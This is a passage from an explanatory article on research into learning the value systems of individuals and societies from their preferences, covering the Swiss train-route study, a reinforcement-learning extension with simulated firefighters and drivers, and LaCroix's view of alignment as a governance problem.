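The tests were also easier than real life. The simulated agents used weighted sums, as the program assumed, and the program received the exact frequencies with which each agent would take each action instead of sample trips. The researchers say it is still unclear how far the results carry over to real data.

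### The value system of a society

*Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, an earlier study by Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025), is about real people. It defines the *value system of a society* as a shared grounding, a set of value systems, and a rule that assigns each person to one of them. On the courier's street, everybody would share the scores for care and service, but one group would have the owner's weights and another her neighbour's.

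The study uses three measures:

- *Coherence* is the share of judgements about single human values, such as which of two trains is more comfortable, that the grounding reproduces.
- *Representativeness* is the share of a person's own choices that her group's value system reproduces, averaged over everybody.
- *Conciseness* is the share of choices on which the two most similar groups disagree. If it is close to 0, at least one group is superfluous.

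The program searches the most coherent groundings for the groups and weights that maximize conciseness / (1 − representativeness). It alternates between moving each person to the best-fitting group and refitting each group's weights.

The data came from 388 train travellers in Switzerland, who each chose between two routes nine times. The routes differed in travel time, price, number of changes and the interval between trains. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues assumed that three human values guided the choices: time efficiency, cost efficiency and comfort. They counted a route as more comfortable if it had both fewer changes and more frequent trains.

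| Method | Choices reproduced | Judgements about meaning reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| No named human values | 96.4% | about half or fewer |
| One group, little priority for meaning | 89.5% | time 64.2%, cost 89.9%, comfort 94.9% |
| One group, meaning first and then weights | 75.0% | 100% |
| One group, meaning and weights together | 80.7% | 100% |
| Three groups, meaning and weights together | 84.5% | 100% |

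The program predicted people's choices more accurately the more it was allowed to depart from what the values' names meant. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues accept the lower accuracy in exchange for an explanation that people can read.

Even a score of 100% for meaning doesn't guarantee that the program has described people's values correctly. For one group, it gave practically all the weight to comfort and none to the other two human values, though Swiss travellers probably do care what a ticket costs. In 28% of the comparisons, one route had fewer changes and the other had more frequent trains, and the researchers had let the program decide which was more comfortable. They suspect that it defined "comfort" to fit whatever people chose.

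This also helps to explain why learning the meaning and the weights together works better than learning them in turn. The supplement to the study gives a small example with three options and two human values. Everyone agrees on these scores:

- Option 1 scores 1 for the first human value and 0 for the second.
- Option 2 scores 0 and 1.
- Option 3 lies between them on both counts, but people have not said exactly where.

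Suppose someone prefers option 1 to option 2, and option 2 to option 3. If option 3 scores 0.3 on both human values, weights of 0.6 and 0.4 give the three options totals of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3, which match that ranking. If option 3 scores 0.3 and 0.7, no weights produce that ranking, because preferring option 1 to option 2 requires more weight on the first human value, and preferring option 2 to option 3 requires more on the second. Both groundings agree with everything people said about the human values, so the program picks the one that fits people's choices.

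That is sensible when the judgements about meaning come from the people concerned. In the train study, the researchers instead worked out the judgements from the features of the routes and never asked the travellers what they found comfortable, so 100% coherence means full agreement with the researchers' definitions.

The three groups seem to reflect real differences between travellers. About 262 travellers were in a group that cared mostly about comfort, 88 in one that cared mostly about time and 38 in one that cared mostly about cost. The program had no information about why anyone was travelling, yet 23% of the time group were on business, compared with 9% of all travellers. People on shopping trips made up 16% of the cost group and 8% of all travellers.

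### Teaching a machine to act for each group

A ranking of routes is enough for a travel website, but a robot also needs a policy. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) extended the method to learn a policy for each group. They tested it on 15 simulated firefighters with five value systems and on 28 simulated agents driving a car, with 14 value systems. The car has to reach its destination (achievement), respect pedestrians (safety) and avoid bumpy roads (comfort).

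Their program keeps generating questions during training about runs that its current policies produce. They compared it with a version that learns only from a fixed set of comparisons, and with an earlier method that also generates questions but doesn't search for groups during training. In the table, "largest loss" is how far the policies learned for the groups fall short of the best possible ones in the worst case.

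| Measure | Fixed data | Earlier method | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighters: preferences reproduced | 91.5% | 92.2% | 96.8% |
| Firefighters: largest loss | 46.7 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Car: preferences reproduced | 77.1% | 89.0% | 90.8% |
| Car: judgements about comfort reproduced | 62.8% | 64.9% | 74.8% |

The fixed-data version got 91.5% of the firefighters' preferences right on comparisons it hadn't seen, only slightly fewer than the earlier method, yet Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues call its policies incompetent. The learned scores were unreliable in the situations that the policies led to. A goal description can therefore rank sampled behaviour well but still produce poor policies when optimised.

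Besides being more accurate, the new method only requires people to report their own preferences and what the human values mean to them, whereas with the earlier method they may have to give preferences under any possible set of weights. But the new method's comparisons of comfort were wrong about a quarter of the time. In eight of ten runs it found four groups of firefighters, though there were five value systems. Only 47.1% of the firefighter groups' policies were exactly among the best possible ones, and two groups with different preferences sometimes ended up with the same policy.

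### Fixed names, shared meanings and weighted sums

All three studies assume that someone has already listed the human values. The list can come from a general psychological theory, such as Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values, or from asking the people a system will affect. Either way, the program can't add a value that the list leaves out.

Suppose the courier can take the Careful route with its camera on or off, and the camera films the neighbours' windows. Both versions score 1 for care and 0.8 for service, so they tie whatever the weights are. If the owner would rather not film her neighbours, this language can't express her strict preference. Adding "privacy" to the list of values would solve the problem, but somebody has to notice the omission first. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* acknowledges that fixed data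 can't reflect later changes in human values, and suggests letting the program choose new questions as it goes along.

The studies also assume that people nearly agree on what each value's name means, though the researchers acknowledge that this is often false. To some people, fairness means a balance of give and take, and to others it means an equal share of the work. The researchers respond that shared meanings do exist in some fields, such as medicine, and that we need them to compare people's weights. If each person had her own idea of care, "twice as much weight on care" would mean something different for everybody.

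That is a good reason to want people to agree, but they may not. Suppose half the people on the street judge care by the state of the flowers and half by the number of complaints, and the program settles on a score of 0.5 for Fast. With the owner's weights, Fast then gets 2 points, the same as Stay. The program is misaligned with her even though it has her weights exactly right. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues list separate groundings for different people as future work, but using them would mean giving up the shared basis that they consider necessary for comparing value systems.

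Weighted sums can't give one human value strict priority over another. The researchers see some merit in this, because a large gain in sustainability can make up for a small loss of efficiency, as it did on the highway. They add that a neural network could combine the scores more flexibly, but nobody could then tell from it what a person cares about.

One proposed compromise is to let the weights depend on context. A driver might generally favour efficiency but switch to sustainability in densely populated areas. This seems promising as long as there are few contexts. If every choice had its own context, some set of weights would fit almost anything a person did, so the weights would no longer explain their behaviour.

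Some people don't weigh human values against each other. Such a person may think it wrong to drive over someone else's flowers, however urgent the parcel is. The researchers reply that their model only has to reproduce the conclusions people reach, not the reasoning behind them, and they plan to test whether it can. It can for the courier's three plans, because Fast comes last whenever care has more weight than service.

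### Whose human values count

The number of groups affects whose concerns a machine takes into account. With a single group, the train study gave cost no weight, so the 38 or so travellers who chose mainly by price had no influence on the result. The study's own formula pointed to two groups, but Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues preferred three because three groups represented people noticeably better. This was a reasonable decision, but it was a judgement and didn't follow from the data alone.

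Other researchers combine everybody's value systems into one. If the courier's owner and her neighbour share a robot and we average their weights, care and service get 1.5 each. Careful then scores 2.7, while Stay and Fast tie at 1.5. The owner strictly prefers Stay to Fast and the neighbour strictly prefers Fast to Stay, so the compromise is misaligned with both. Keeping them in separate groups avoids this only while each has her own robot, because a shared robot must either go or stay when the gate is locked.

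LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that such conflicts make alignment a matter of governance, and not of engineering alone. In his view, we should ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and at what cost. He borrows from the economics of delegation, where a *principal* gives a task to an *agent*, and identifies three sources of misalignment:

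- The system's objective may not capture what the principal wants.
- The principal may not be able to see or check what the system does.
- Different principals may want different things, and the system may serve some at the expense of others.

These problems can make each other worse. LaCroix's example is predictive policing, in which a program learns from biased records of past arrests. The records are a poor measure of crime, they don't show how the bias arose, and the communities most affected have the least opportunity to correct the program.

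Measuring care by complaints has the same faults on a small scale. Complaints are a poor stand-in for damage, leave out whatever nobody sees, and come only from residents who are at home.

LaCroix agrees with earlier accounts that alignment involves human values, but criticises them for not providing a way to decide which values should guide a system. His own account doesn't settle this either, and leaves the choice to institutions in which affected people can contest decisions. McKinlay and colleagues reach a similar view from their survey, defining alignment as an ongoing process that has to balance the conflicting demands of different groups.

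They also cite a 2021 review by Zoshak and Dew, which found that Western ethical values dominated the design of artificial moral agents. Their own survey excluded 13 papers because they were not in English, so it may underrepresent non-Western traditions too.

Letting people contest a grounding can change how the options rank. On the courier's street, a resident who works all day might object that complaints miss any damage done while she is out, and ask for someone to inspect the flower beds instead. Fast would then score 0 for care again, and it would rank last under the owner's weights.
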